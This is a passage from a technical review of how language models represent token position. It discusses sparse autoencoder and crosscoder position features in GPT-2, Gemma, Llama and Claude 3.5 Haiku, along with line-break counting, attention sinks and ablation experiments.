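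Position features fail in the same way. At late positions, features for much earlier positions became active again, so the dictionary's output corresponded to the wrong part of the text. The helix would produce such repeats because vectors one turn apart differ mainly in height. The researchers suggested that some further training on longer texts might fix the SAE, but they did not test this.

They added that SAEs trained on the rotary Pythia models do not seem to have this problem. This would be expected if those models lack position vectors, but it doesn't show that they lack position information. If a head attends equally to every token so far, the share of attention that goes to BOS falls from 1 to about 0.008 over the first 128 positions, and only to 0.001 by position 1,023. An SAE trained on short contexts would already have seen nearly the whole range of that signal, so it would not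 fail on longer texts.

The failure also extends past layer 0. In the tests on full-length texts, degradation was worst in layers 1 to 4, while the SAE at the end of the model still did fairly well up to about position 200. One of the testers doubted that the position vectors could explain the failures after layer 0, because activations there are about ten times larger and the original vectors make up only a small part of them. This argument assumes that GPT-2 leaves the vectors unchanged, but its first MLP transforms them.

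### Position after the first layer

GPT-2's layers could erase the position vectors or obscure them with other outputs, so position features deep in the model would be evidence that GPT-2 maintains position information.

Some of the evidence comes from the model's own neurons rather than from dictionary features. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-2 models trained from five random starting points and looked for MLP neurons that recur in all of them. To find position neurons, they computed the mutual information between a neuron's activation and the token's position, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. They found neurons whose activation follows absolute position, in various patterns, rather than the token or its context. These neurons are concentrated in layers 0 to 2. A neuron in layer 2,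 the third layer, can behave like this only if position information has survived the first two layers or the model has recomputed it.

GPT-2's early MLPs read position from the residual stream and write new functions of it back. Gurnee and colleagues found these neurons somewhat surprising, because the position table could have contained the same patterns from the start, with less noise.

Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, examined how the first MLP transforms position vectors. They passed each position vector through the MLP alone and computed $p_m + \text{MLP}(p_m)$. They then compared this sum with the change the position vector made to the MLP's result on real tokens, leaving out attention and normalisation. The median cosine similarity was above 0.82 at every position. So the first MLP turns position into a new signal that is much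 the same whichever word is present, which makes it easy for a dictionary to learn. With attention and normalisation included, they could compare the two only at the first position, where the similarity was 0.76.

They also showed that later layers depend on the transformed signal. GPT-2 has an attention sink at its first token, meaning that later tokens give the first token a large share of their attention, whichever token it is. In their test on 40-token texts, the average share was 0.563. Swapping the original vectors of the first two positions after the first layer barely changed the share, to 0.557, while swapping the transformed signals instead reduced it to 0.035. The experiment tested only the sink, and did not test how later layers distinguish position 60 from position 61. But it means that searching a later layer's dictionary for GPT-2's original position vectors could miss the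 signal that the model uses.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, found position features much deeper in the model, at layer 8 of GPT-2 small's 12. Their SAEs keep the $k$ largest activations on each token and set the rest to zero, with no sparsity term in the loss. They looked at the densest features, those active on the largest share of tokens, in SAEs of different sizes and with different training settings. The three densest were always these:

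| Feature at layer 8 | Share of tokens on which it is active |
|---|---|
| Increasingly active later in the context | about 40% |
| Increasingly active earlier in the context, except at the first position | about 35% |
| Strongest at the first position | about 30% |

The same features recur in differently trained dictionaries, so they are unlikely to be an accident of one SAE. Someone who inspected a separately trained SAE for GPT-2 small similarly found that three of its nine densest features depended on position. These three were active on 63%, 37% and 34% of tokens.

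About 95% of the tokens that activate the first-position feature are at other positions. First tokens make up only 1.6% of the data, since the training contexts had 64 tokens. The feature's value is nearly always between 14.6 and 14.8 on the first token and much smaller elsewhere. Gao and colleagues could not interpret the smaller values and attributed them to interference. The feature is weak evidence about learned position vectors in particular, since rotary models have attention sinks too.

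The rising and falling features are more specific to place in the text, but much coarser than the bumps at layer 0. Context length may account for part of the difference. Sixty-four tokens cover about an eighth of a turn of the helix, an arc that departs from a straight line by only a tenth of its length. If the signal at layer 8 still follows the helix, one direction would describe it fairly well, and since feature activations can't be negative, the SAE would use one feature for each end. GPT-2 may also keep only rough information about position by layer 8. The two SAEs differ in layer, context length and training method, so comparing them can't separate these explanations.

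The layer-8 features don't show where their signal comes from, since GPT-2's causal mask could also produce activations that rise or fall through the text.

An informal study from 2025 tried to trace the source. Its author trained SAEs on all 12 layers of GPT-2 small and plotted the average feature activation at each of the 1,024 positions. In most layers, this average rose and fell twice over the context, in line with the helix's two turns, but in layers 1 to 3 it rose and fell four times. To remove the position information, the author then tried setting the position vectors to zero and shuffling them among the positions. The waves disappeared in both cases.

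This is the most direct evidence that the learned vectors affect dictionary features throughout the model, but it has several weaknesses. The plotted quantity is an average over the whole dictionary, so it shows that position influences the activations without identifying any position feature. The standard training setup used sequences of 128 tokens, so most of each plot may lie in the range where GPT-2 SAEs are known to fail. Both interventions also made the model's predictions and the SAEs' reconstructions worse, though shuffling did less harm than zeroing, and a damaged model could lose the pattern for other reasons.

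The author suspected that the four waves come from some operation that doubles the frequency of the position signal, but called the idea speculative. A simpler explanation would be two features that point to opposite sides of the helix, each active on a different half of every turn. Their average would peak twice per turn, giving four peaks over the context without any new operation in the model.

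Shuffling the position vectors could support a better test than the one the author ran. It changes only which position gets which vector, so it would scramble a smooth wave over positions at layer 0 almost by definition. Sorting the averages by the vector each token received, instead of by the token's place in the text, should restore the wave at layer 0. If this also restored the wave at layer 8, the learned vectors would be the wave's source, because the causal mask depends only on a token's place in the text.

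## Position features in dictionaries trained on rotary models

SAEs trained on rotary language models contain position features. In Gemma 2 2B, a small rotary model from Google, some features track a token's distance from the start of the text, and others track its distance from the start of the sentence or paragraph. The features for absolute position are coarse. They distinguish early tokens from late ones, but none of the studies below found a feature for a specific range of positions, such as tokens 50 to 70.

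### Dense features in Gemma 2 2B

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) investigates why SAEs learn dense features, defined as features active on more than 10% of tokens. Training penalises activity, so these features could result from a flaw in the method. They could also correspond to something the model represents on most tokens, and position is an obvious candidate because every token has one.

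They used the Gemma Scope SAEs for the residual stream, with about 16,000 features per layer, and ran Gemma 2 2B on 5,000 contexts of 1,024 tokens. For each dense feature with decoder direction $u$, they computed the projection $u^\top x_m$ at every position $m$. They used the projection instead of the feature's activation, which is zero below a threshold, because they suspected that the direction carries position information even when the activation is zero.

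They then compared the projection with three distances: from the start of the input, from the last newline and from the last full stop. Their measure was Spearman's rank correlation $\rho$, which compares only the order of two lists. It is 1 if the projection always rises with distance, −1 if it always falls, and near 0 if there is no overall trend in either direction. They counted a feature as a position feature if $|\rho|$ was above 0.4, and found three classes:

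- Context-position features follow the distance from the start of the input, which is absolute position. They occur throughout the model's 26 layers.
- Paragraph features follow the distance from the last newline, and are prominent before layer 10.
- Sentence features follow the distance from the last full stop, and are also prominent before layer 10.

In each class, these features were clearly distinct from the other dense features. The paragraph and sentence classes are hard to separate because newlines and full stops tend to occur together, and features that correlated with one distance usually correlated with the other.

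A paragraph feature in layer 5 seems to track where a paragraph really begins, rather than simply responding to newline tokens. When Sun and colleagues added newlines to a text as formatting, without starting new paragraphs, the feature did not respond to them. The model has to infer from the content where a paragraph begins, so the distance from the last newline is only a proxy for what this feature tracks.

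They also tested whether dense features come from the activations or from the training procedure. They trained an SAE on layer 25, the last layer. They then removed the subspace spanned by its dense features from the activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. If the training procedure alone produced dense features, the new SAE should have had about as many as the first, but it had far fewer. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary features did not have this effect. The results were the same for dictionaries of about 16,000 and 33,000 features.

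This gives good evidence that dense features reflect something in the activations, but little about position in particular. Many of the dense features at layer 25 have other roles, such as promoting next tokens that start with a given letter. Sun and colleagues did not repeat the experiment in the early layers, where the sentence and paragraph features are.

### What a correlation of 0.4 means

A correlation of 0.4 is a loose standard, since position then accounts for only about 16% of the variance in the ranks. A feature can also pass without following position across the whole context. If a direction separates the first 165 tokens from the other 859 but is random within each group, its rank correlation with absolute position still has a magnitude of about 0.41. Some of the context-position features may therefore mark only the opening of a text, where a signal based on attention to BOS would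 be strongest.

The test would also miss features like those at GPT-2's input, each of which is active over one short stretch of positions. A direction that marked only positions 200 to 300 would have a correlation of about 0.15 in magnitude, because the projection rises and then falls. A feature active on 20 positions out of 1,024 would not be tested at all, since it is active on 2% of tokens, below the 10% cut-off for dense features. The study therefore doesn't show that Gemma 2 2B lacks such features.

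A more serious problem is that content changes systematically through a document. News articles open with places and full names, then switch to pronouns and surnames. A feature for "first mention of a person" would correlate with absolute position even if the model had no information about position. Averaging over 5,000 contexts doesn't remove this effect, because many documents change in the same way. Sentences have a similar pattern, since some kinds of word are more common at the start. Sun and colleagues note that a sentence feature in layer 5 is especially strong in topic sentences, and that some of their position features also pass their test for features that respond to nouns, verbs and other content words.

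Placing the same passage after different amounts of unrelated text would distinguish the two explanations. A feature's activation should change with the amount of preceding text if it tracks absolute position, but not if it tracks the passage's content. Sun and colleagues did not run this test. They intervened on two other classes of dense feature but not on the position features, so the evidence for the position features is correlational. They also report explaining fewer than half of the dense features.

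I still expect some of the context-position features to be genuine, because the causal mask and a distinctive first token are enough to put absolute position into the residual stream. I base this on the equations, and the correlations alone don't establish it.

### Character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Boundary-relative position is easier to study because researchers can choose where the boundaries go. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) examined how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. Predicting a newline depends on how many characters the current line already has, how long lines are in the document, and whether the next word will fit. They removed all newlines from a collection of prose and rewrapped it at fixed widths between 15 and 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted line breaks with high probability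 at every width.

The dictionary in this study is a crosscoder with 10 million features. A crosscoder is a sparse dictionary that learns one set of features across several layers. Gurnee and colleagues averaged each feature's activation over all tokens with the same line character count, which is the number of characters since the last newline. For ten features, this average varied smoothly and strongly with the count. Each of the ten is active over a range of counts that overlaps with its neighbours' ranges, and the ranges get wider further along the line. Two of the features they first noticed were active at around 35 to 55 characters and around 45 to 65 characters.

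The ten features each cover part of a single curve. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer-2 residual stream at each of 150 counts and found that six dimensions contain 95% of the variance among these averages. Within those dimensions, the averages form a twisting curve that resembles a helix in the first three. Two or three features are active at any point on the curve, and together the ten reconstruct it closely.

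Crosscoders of different sizes learned features with very similar ranges. In this case, the number of position features seems to depend mostly on the model rather than on the dictionary's width, although some features did split into versions for different line widths.

Two interventions show that the model uses this curve. When Gurnee and colleagues set the main dimensions of the curve to zero in one early layer, predictions became much worse where the next token was a newline and hardly changed elsewhere. They also changed the count directly. One prompt ended 42 characters into a line, and the next word, "aluminum.", needed ten more. They subtracted the average activation $\mu_{42}$ for the true count and added the average for another count $c$:

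$$x' = x - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

Doing this in three neighbouring early layers, with a matching change to the previous token, altered the model's line-breaking. Changing only the curve's six dimensions was enough to have this effect.

The model computes the count with attention heads. At the start of a line, several first-layer heads attend to the last newline, then spread their attention over recent tokens as the line continues. One head switches after about four tokens, and others switch at different distances. The amount of attention on the newline therefore indicates the token's position in the line, much as attention to BOS can indicate absolute position. The heads also correct for the lengths of the tokens they attend to. Together, five first-layer heads predict the count with an $R^2$ (share of variance explained) of 0.93.

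### Heads that detect the end of a line

Other heads compare the count with the width of earlier lines, which the model stores at the newline tokens. Let $c_i$ be the direction for a count of $i$ characters and $w_k$ the direction for a line width of $k$. A boundary head scores the match between the current token and an earlier newline with

$$c_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, w_k$$

In the residual stream, the directions for counts and widths are not aligned usefully for this comparison. The head's matrices rotate one curve relative to the other, so the score is highest when $k$ is slightly larger than $i$. As a result, the head attends strongly to the newline when the current line is nearly full, whatever the line width.

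One boundary head can't measure the remaining space precisely, because its output is similar with 5 and with 17 characters left. The model combines several heads with different offsets, each most sensitive over a different range, and their summed output distinguishes all the values well.

Gurnee and colleagues used this account to construct a kind of optical illusion. Some of the counting heads attend to the string "@@" in records of code changes, where it can mark a new starting point. Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose drew the heads' attention away from the newline and disrupted the model's prediction of a line break. Of the 180 two-character strings they tried, most left the newline as the top prediction. The strings that disrupted it were mainly code symbols or delimiters that also drew the heads' attention away from the newline.

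This evidence for position features is much stronger than the correlations in Gemma 2 2B. But Gurnee and colleagues do not state which position encoding Claude 3.5 Haiku uses, so I do not count their study as evidence about rotary models.

### Character counts in open rotary models

Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, repeated part of the linebreak study using models whose position encoding is public. They wrapped 1,000 web documents into lines of at most 150 characters and trained a linear probe at each layer to predict the line character count. For three of the models, they also looked for SAE features whose average activation varied strongly with the count.

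| Model | Position encoding | Best layer for the probe | Probe $R^2$ | Character-count features in the SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Rotary | 11 | 0.87 | Clear peaks |
| Qwen3 8B | Rotary | 5 | 0.85 | Not examined |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Rotary | 5 | 0.79 | Clear peaks |
| Pythia 160M | Rotary | 3 | 0.74 | Not examined |
| Pythia 410M | Rotary | 6 | 0.72 | Not examined |
| Gemma 3 4B | Rotary | 18 | 0.49 | Not examined |
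| GPT-2 | Learned | 6 | 0.36 | Less clean, with peaks towards the ends of the line |

The Llama and Gemma features resemble those in Claude 3.5 Haiku. One Llama feature peaks at about 62 characters and one Gemma feature at about 69, and the peaks of the top 20 features in each model cover nearly the whole line. When Sinii and Balagansky projected the average activations onto the directions of the selected features, the resulting curve nearly matched the original in both models.

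These results are the clearest evidence of sharply tuned position features in rotary models. They also largely avoid the problem of content changing with position, because the line breaks fall at arbitrary places in the prose, so the words 60 characters into a line are, on average, much like those 20 characters in. Wrapping pushes long words onto the next line, but this mainly affects the start and end of each line.

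Sinii and Balagansky also used a single line width, so a feature could measure distance from the start of the line or distance to its end. For example, a feature that peaks 100 characters into a 150-character line also peaks about 50 characters from the end. Gurnee and colleagues could tell the two apart because they varied the width. Sinii and Balagansky ran no interventions either, so they don't show that Llama or Gemma uses these features to break lines.

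GPT-2's poor result shows that a learned position table does not guarantee good boundary-relative features, but position encoding may have little to do with that result. Even GPT-2 XL predicted only 19.7% of the line breaks correctly, compared with 63.8% for the much smaller Pythia 410M. Sinii and Balagansky suspect that training data explains most of the gap. If a model's training data contains little text with fixed line widths, learning to count characters would do little to reduce its training loss.

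Rotary models don't represent every kind of boundary-relative position this finely. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) used Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and 9B to study indentation in Python code and row numbers in tables. For both, the features mostly detected the boundary value, such as the first row or no indentation, and gave little detail about other values. In the 2B model, four features appeared among the top 20 for more than one task, and all four detected zero values. Bassi and Tomar call them "beginning of structure" features. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, Gurnee and colleagues found families of features for particular rows and columns of a table.

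Bassi and Tomar also found that attention heads rearrange the directions for different indentation levels much more in Qwen3 4B than in the Gemma models. They suggest that Qwen's rotary encoding may be one reason, but Gemma 2 also uses rotary encoding, so rotary encoding alone cannot explain the difference.

### Reconstruction error along the text

Plotting how well a dictionary reconstructs activations at each point in the text is another way to look for position in it. In *Understanding positional features in layer 0 SAEs*, Chughtai and Lau remark that Pythia SAEs seem to avoid the failure of GPT-2's SAEs on long texts, but they give no data and name no layers. An SAE at the input to Pythia's first layer receives only token embeddings, so it could not fail in this way, and the remark would be informative only about later layers.

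Lieberum and colleagues did publish measurements for Gemma 2 9B. They plotted the reconstruction error of middle-layer SAEs with about 131,000 features against position in the sequence. The error was close to zero at the start and rose rapidly over the first few tokens. After that, it depended on where in the layer the SAE read its activations:

- For attention outputs, the error kept rising but was almost flat after 100 tokens.
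- For MLP outputs, it peaked at around the tenth token and then fell slightly.
- For the residual stream, it rose throughout and levelled off more gradually.

The activations at the start of a text must therefore differ systematically from later ones, but the SAEs need not contain position features to produce this difference. The first token after BOS can attend only to BOS and itself, so its activation has at most one possible value per vocabulary token. The next token's activation depends on a pair of tokens, and the number of possible values multiplies with each further token. Early activations may simply be less varied and so easier to reconstruct. Lieberum and colleagues offer a related explanation for the difference between attention and MLP outputs: attention is most useful when there is a lot of earlier text to draw on, while much of what MLPs process is short phrases.

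The curves have no sudden jump like the one in GPT-2's SAEs. However, the test sequences came from the same distribution as the training data, so this did not test how the SAEs behave on unfamiliar lengths.

### Transcoders

Transcoders trained on rotary models have not been tested for position features. The evidence from Gemma and Llama comes entirely from SAEs, and the evidence from Claude 3.5 Haiku comes from a crosscoder. I found no search for position features in transcoders for Gemma, Llama, Qwen or Pythia. Lieberum and colleagues trained transcoders on Gemma 2 2B but evaluated only SAEs by position. Gurnee and colleagues shared transcoder attribution graphs for a linebreak prompt on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B but did not analyse them.

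The SAE results don't settle whether transcoders learn position features, because a transcoder learns one only if position changes the MLP's output. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, attention heads can produce a good character count before any MLP has contributed to it, and other attention heads compare the count with the line width. If Gemma works the same way, an SAE could find the count in the residual stream while the transcoders in the same layers contained no feature for it. A later MLP may still use the result of that comparison, for example to compute whether the next word fits in the remaining space.

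The necessary dictionaries already exist. Researchers could run the wrapped texts through the Gemma 2 2B transcoders and average each feature's activation by character count and, separately, by absolute position. The search could start at the first layer in Gemma, but it would have to start at the second in Pythia because Pythia's attention and MLP run in parallel.

### Comparison with GPT-2

GPT-2 and the rotary models differ most clearly at the input to the first layer, where only GPT-2 has position vectors for a dictionary to learn. In deeper layers, their features for absolute position look much more alike.

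| Model and layer | Kind of position | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, input to the first layer | Absolute | About 50 features, each covering a short range of the first 128 positions |
| GPT-2 small, layer 8 | Absolute | Dense features that rise or fall through the context, and one that is strongest at the first token |
| Gemma 2 2B, all layers | Absolute | Dense features that correlate with distance from the start |
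| Gemma 2 2B, mainly before layer 10 | Distance from a newline or full stop | Dense features that correlate with the distance |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 11, and Llama 3.1 8B, layer 5 | Characters since the last newline | Features with peaks at different counts |
| GPT-2, layer 6 | Characters since the last newline | Less clean features, mostly strongest towards the ends of the line |

Sun and colleagues found that dense features in both Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 small tend to come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. The rising and falling features at GPT-2's layer 8 could be one such pair, and a context-position direction in Gemma could produce another.

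Some of the apparent difference in sharpness comes from the methods. The search at GPT-2's input was well suited to finding short ranges because it looked for high average activation at any position. Sun and colleagues looked for overall trends in dense features, which is not a good way to find short ranges. Applying the first method to absolute position in Gemma or Llama SAEs would make the comparison fairer, but none of the studies above did this.

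*How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (Mannes, Maturi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to comparing the two encodings with the same method. Mannes and colleagues examined four vision transformers with learned position vectors and four with rotary encoding, all of which divide an image into a 14-by-14 grid of patches and treat each patch as a token. In the models with learned vectors, SAEs with 3,840 features contained about 20 that each responded to particular rows or columns. To measure how concentrated a feature was, they divided its average activation in its most active row or column by its average over the whole grid. The position features in the learned-vector models scored between 5.2 and 9.8 on average, depending on the model. In the rotary models, the most selective features they found scored at most 3.4.

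The rotary models' activations still contained information about position. Linear probes on an early layer identified the row and column of edge patches with 95–100% accuracy and those of interior patches with 14–56% accuracy, compared with about 7% by chance. The edge of the image seems to give these models a fixed reference point, much as the start of the text can in a language model.

This study gives reason not to treat an SAE's lack of sharp position features as proof that the model doesn't represent position. But it is weak evidence that rotary models lack such features, because the SAEs were less reliable on rotary models. In one of them, replacing the activations with their reconstructions changed the measure of spatial structure by up to 0.21, on a scale where 1 means that closer patches are always more similar. The models also differed in their training. Image models have no causal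 mask, so the result may not carry over to language models.

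## Ablation and retraining experiments on the source of absolute position

A correlation between a feature and a token's position can't show where the position information comes from or whether the model uses it. Experiments that remove something from the model give better evidence. They show that a causal model can compute absolute position without any position encoding, but they are less clear about rotary models. In the most dramatic result, a rotary model stops working when its first four tokens lose their position information, though this is more likely due to damage to its attention sink than to the lost position information itself.

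### Models trained without a position encoding

The earliest of these experiments left the encoding out from the start. Haviv and colleagues trained models with no encoding, with learned position vectors, with fixed sinusoidal vectors, and with ALiBi, which lowers each attention score in proportion to the relative offset. They compared perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, for which lower is better. These are the results for models with 1.3 billion parameters:

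| Position encoding | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 13.10 |
| Learned vectors | 13.05 |
| Sinusoidal vectors | 12.93 |
| ALiBi | 12.51 |

Learned vectors like GPT-2's improved perplexity by 0.05, while ALiBi improved it by 0.59. The gap was larger at 125 million parameters, where the gains were 0.11 and 2.21. This may mean that a causal model can compute absolute position by itself but benefits from being given relative offsets.

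Haviv and colleagues also trained a small ReLU network at each layer to predict a token's index, from 0 to 1,023. In the model with no position encoding, the predictions were no better than chance at the start of the model. Within four layers they were more accurate than those from the ALiBi model, and by the middle layer they were about as accurate as those from the model with learned vectors. All the models lost much of this information in their final layers. Finding absolute position halfway through a model therefore doesn't show whether it came from the encoding.

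Two further tests examined whether the model needs this information. Shuffling the tokens before a given token raised the loss on that token from about 4 to about 11. When Haviv and colleagues trained a model with neither an encoding nor a causal mask, its perplexity was 147, compared with about 4 for the same design with any of the encodings. Both results show that the model needs word order and that the mask can supply it. But a model that used only the order of neighbouring words, without counting from the start, would fail in the same way.

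The mask could provide position through a token count or, as Zuo and colleagues proposed in 2025, through the similarity of neighbouring vectors. They measured how often a token's vector is more similar to a nearer predecessor than to a more distant one, which would be about 50% by chance. In an untrained six-layer model, the rate was 49% for the token embeddings and 97% after the first layer. After training on digit reversal, it was 91% after the first layer and 83% after the last. The pattern persists through training better than the steady fall in vector length does, though the inputs had only about 20 tokens.

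### Separating position from content

Removing position from a trained model first requires some way to separate it from content. Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, do this by averaging. They run a model on many texts and split the activation at position $m$ of text $c$ into four parts:

$$x_{c,m} = \mu + \text{pos}_m + \text{ctx}_c + \text{resid}_{c,m}$$

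Here $\mu$ is the average over all texts and positions. The position mean is the average at position $m$ over all texts, and $\text{pos}_m$ is the position mean minus $\mu$. Similarly, $\text{ctx}_c$ is the average over text $c$ minus $\mu$, and the last term is the remainder. With 6,400 texts, chance differences in content shift each position mean by only about 1/80 of the activations' usual spread.

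Song and Zhong compared the strongest direction of variation in $\text{pos}_m$ with the strongest direction in the activations as a whole. On web text, the ratio averaged 0.84 across the layers of GPT-2, 0.30 in BLOOM, which uses ALiBi, and 0.14 in Llama 2, a rotary model. Llama 2's ratio ranged from 0.07 on Wikipedia text to 0.21 on code. Its position means occupied about nine dimensions, compared with about eleven in GPT-2. A rotary model's activations thus differ systematically by position, but these differences are much smaller relative to overall variation than in GPT-2.

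Some of the differences could still come from documents that begin and end in similar ways. To check how much the pattern depends on ordinary text, Song and Zhong ran BLOOM on random tokens and found a similar low-dimensional shape. Content is therefore an unlikely explanation for BLOOM, but the test doesn't rule it out for Llama 2.

Averaging also misses some position information. The position means are all equal if a signal's spread changes with position but its average does not, or if the signal points in a different direction in each text. Position means therefore capture only the part of the signal that is the same across texts, which is also the part a sparse dictionary could most easily learn as a position feature.

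### Removing position from the first four tokens

Dong and colleagues used position means to test where a model's position information comes from. They trained variants of TinyLlama, a rotary model with 1.1 billion parameters, on another 50 billion tokens. One kept the rotary encoding, one switched to ALiBi and one had no position encoding. After the first layer, only about the first four tokens had clearly distinct position means. By the seventh layer, the means differed at every position. This suggested that position information spreads from the first tokens to the rest.

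They tested the idea by editing the value vectors of those first tokens, which determine what other tokens receive when they attend to them. A value vector is the sum of $u$, the average over all positions, a position-specific part $p$, and a content part $c$. The position mean is $u + p$. They removed different parts and measured perplexity:

| Part removed from the first four tokens' values | What remains | TinyLlama, rotary | TinyLlama, no encoding | Llama 3 8B |
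|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $u + p + c$ | 6.06 | 7.56 | 6.74 |
| Position-specific part | $u + c$ | Over 1,000 | Over 1,000 | Over 1,000 |
| Whole position mean | $c$ | 12.28 | Over 1,000 | 17.20 |
| Entire value | 0 | 11.98 | Over 1,000 | 16.27 |
| Content | $u + p$ | 6.63 | 8.20 | 17.60 |

Removing the position-specific part also raised perplexity from 7.08 to over 1,000 in another rotary model, Yi-9B, and from 7.97 to 217 in Qwen1.5 7B. The same edit to later tokens, 4 to 256, in the rotary TinyLlama raised perplexity only from 6.06 to 6.11. Dong and colleagues conclude that the first tokens act as anchors from which later tokens get their position information.

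### Position or the attention sink

Deleting the entire value raises the rotary TinyLlama's perplexity only to 11.98, but removing just the position-specific part does far more harm. Since both edits remove the position-specific part, the extra harm in the rotary models must come mainly from what the smaller edit leaves behind, rather than from the loss of position information.

The attention sink is a plausible explanation. Suppose a head gives 60% of its attention to the first token when no other token is relevant, and that token's value is close to zero, so the head writes very little. Ignoring content, $u + p$ is then about zero for this token, so $p$ is about $-u$. Subtracting $p$ changes the value from roughly zero to roughly $u$, and the head now writes an unwanted $0.6u$ at every later position. Many heads would add errors of this kind at once. Deleting the value would hardly change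 what such a head writes. This explanation assumes that values at the sink are small, and the perplexities alone are not enough to confirm that.

It would also explain a second measurement. For tokens past the 256th, Dong and colleagues compared the position means before and after each edit. In the rotary TinyLlama, the cosine similarity was 0.84 after they deleted the values entirely and 0.17 after they removed only the position-specific part. They took low similarity to mean that later tokens had lost position information. But adding the same large vector at every position would also lower the similarity, even if the later positions still differed from one another as much as before.

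Other results confirm that losing the sink can accompany damage on this scale. Llama 3 8B's perplexity also exceeds 1,000 past its training length. Dong and colleagues found that the sink's share of attention falls from 0.467 within the training length to 0.005 between 1.5 and 2 times that length. They attribute the damage to unfamiliar position means. *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* (2026) instead attributes it to the loss of the sink. In its account, queries and other tokens' keys normally point in opposite directions, which gives negative scores, while the sink's key is close to zero and so receives attention by default. At unfamiliar offsets, the rotation mixes the queries and keys together, and other tokens outscore the sink. The position means become unfamiliar and the sink is lost at the same time, so long texts alone can't separate the explanations.

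The sink does depend on some position information. When Dong and colleagues removed the position means from queries and keys, attention to the first tokens fell sharply, both in the rotary model and in the one without an encoding. But to form a sink at the start of the text, a model only needs to recognise the start, not distinguish position 200 from position 800.

Models seem to recognise the start of a text by both its token and its position. Ruscio and colleagues moved the BOS token to position 8 in Llama 3.2 1B, and a sink appeared there with an attention share of 0.92. They conclude that sinks follow the token, although position 0 still had a share of 0.59. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) swapped BOS with the sixteenth token in Llama 2 7B. The sink score at the sixteenth position rose from almost zero to 0.76, while the score at the first position barely changed, from 0.93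 to 0.92. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, traced the sink at position 0 to a circuit in two transformer blocks that needs only causal attention and no particular content. The studies disagree about what happens when BOS is not at the start. Ruscio and colleagues found that an uncommon token at position 0 in Llama 3.2 1B got a share below 0.05, but *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* reports a score of 0.89 for an ordinary first token in the 3B version. Replacing BOS may therefore leave intact part of the model's marker for the start of the text.

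A better test of absolute position would leave the first tokens unchanged. Dong and colleagues did something close to this with their model variant that had no position encoding and was trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens. At one early layer, they kept the first four tokens unchanged and gave later tokens new position means, made by stretching the original means over a longer range. On books cut to 4,096 tokens, perplexity fell from over 1,000 to 15.58, compared with 11.92 for the unedited model at 2,048 tokens.

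This is stronger evidence that position means at ordinary tokens affect a model's predictions, although part of the benefit may come from helping late tokens attend to the sink again. It also comes from a model with no other source of position. For rotary models, the closest evidence suggests the opposite, since removing the position-specific part from the values of tokens 4 to 256 made little difference. However, that edit left the queries and keys unchanged, and position could affect attention directly through them.

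### Absolute position in attention scores

Ruscio and colleagues looked for absolute position in the attention scores of rotary models. If position affected a score only through the rotation, the average score for a pair of tokens would depend only on their relative offset. They fitted each head's scores $s_{mn}$ with a separate free value for every offset $m-n$. They then added $m$ and $n$ as linear predictors and measured how much more of the variance the fit explained:

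$$\Delta R^2 = R^2_{\text{offset and position}} - R^2_{\text{offset}}$$

They call this quantity leakage. A value of 0.02 means that absolute position explains another 2% of the variance in a head's scores.

On 256-token passages from Wikipedia, mean leakage was 0.014 in Llama 3.2 3B, 0.015 in Qwen 2.5 3B and 0.018 in Mistral 7B. Individual heads reached 0.11 in Qwen and 0.24 in Mistral. In Llama 3.2 1B, mean leakage was about the same on random tokens as on natural text, so it doesn't come from the way documents begin and end. The correlations between dense features and position in Gemma 2 were measured without a similar control.

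Most of the leakage occurs near the start of the text. In Llama 3.2 3B, it depends on the attending token's position as follows:

| Position of the attending token | Leakage |
|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0.296 |
| 5–11 | 0.080 |
| 12–24 | 0.032 |
| 25–49 | 0.016 |
| 50–99 | 0.011 |
| 100–199 | 0.008 |
| 200–255 | 0.003 |

Qwen and Mistral show the same decline, as we would expect if position came from the attention that each token gives to BOS.

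The measure probably underestimates the amount of position information because it detects only linear trends in position. Over 256 positions, a straight line captures about 13% of the variance in a signal proportional to $1/(m+1)$.

### What removing the causal mask can show

To find the source of the leakage, Ruscio and colleagues removed the causal mask from the trained models, so that every token could attend to the whole passage. Mean leakage fell to 35% of its original value in Llama 3.2 3B, 12% in Mistral and 9% in Qwen. They attribute the drop to the softmax denominator, which has more terms at later positions when the mask is present, and the remaining leakage to position information in the residual stream.

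This division doesn't fit their definition of leakage, which uses the scores before the softmax and its denominator are applied. If a head's scores depend only on offset, $\Delta R^2$ is zero however many terms the softmax sums. A denominator in one layer can affect the scores in a later layer, but only by changing what the heads write to the residual stream. On this definition, the mask and the residual stream are two steps in one process and can't each have a separate share.

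The first layer's queries and keys come only from token embeddings, so removing the mask can't change any of its scores before the softmax, and its leakage should stay exactly the same. However, Ruscio and colleagues report that leakage in Mistral's first layer falls to about half its original value without the mask. Leakage falls to between 0.50 and 0.70 of its original value in every layer of Llama 3.2 3B, and to between 0.15 and 0.30 in every layer of Qwen.

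Their code may have measured the logarithm of the attention weights, which equals the score minus the logarithm of the denominator. The denominator would then contribute as they say. But this measure would also show leakage in a model with no position information in its residual stream, because the denominator changes over the first few positions even when the scores depend only on offset.

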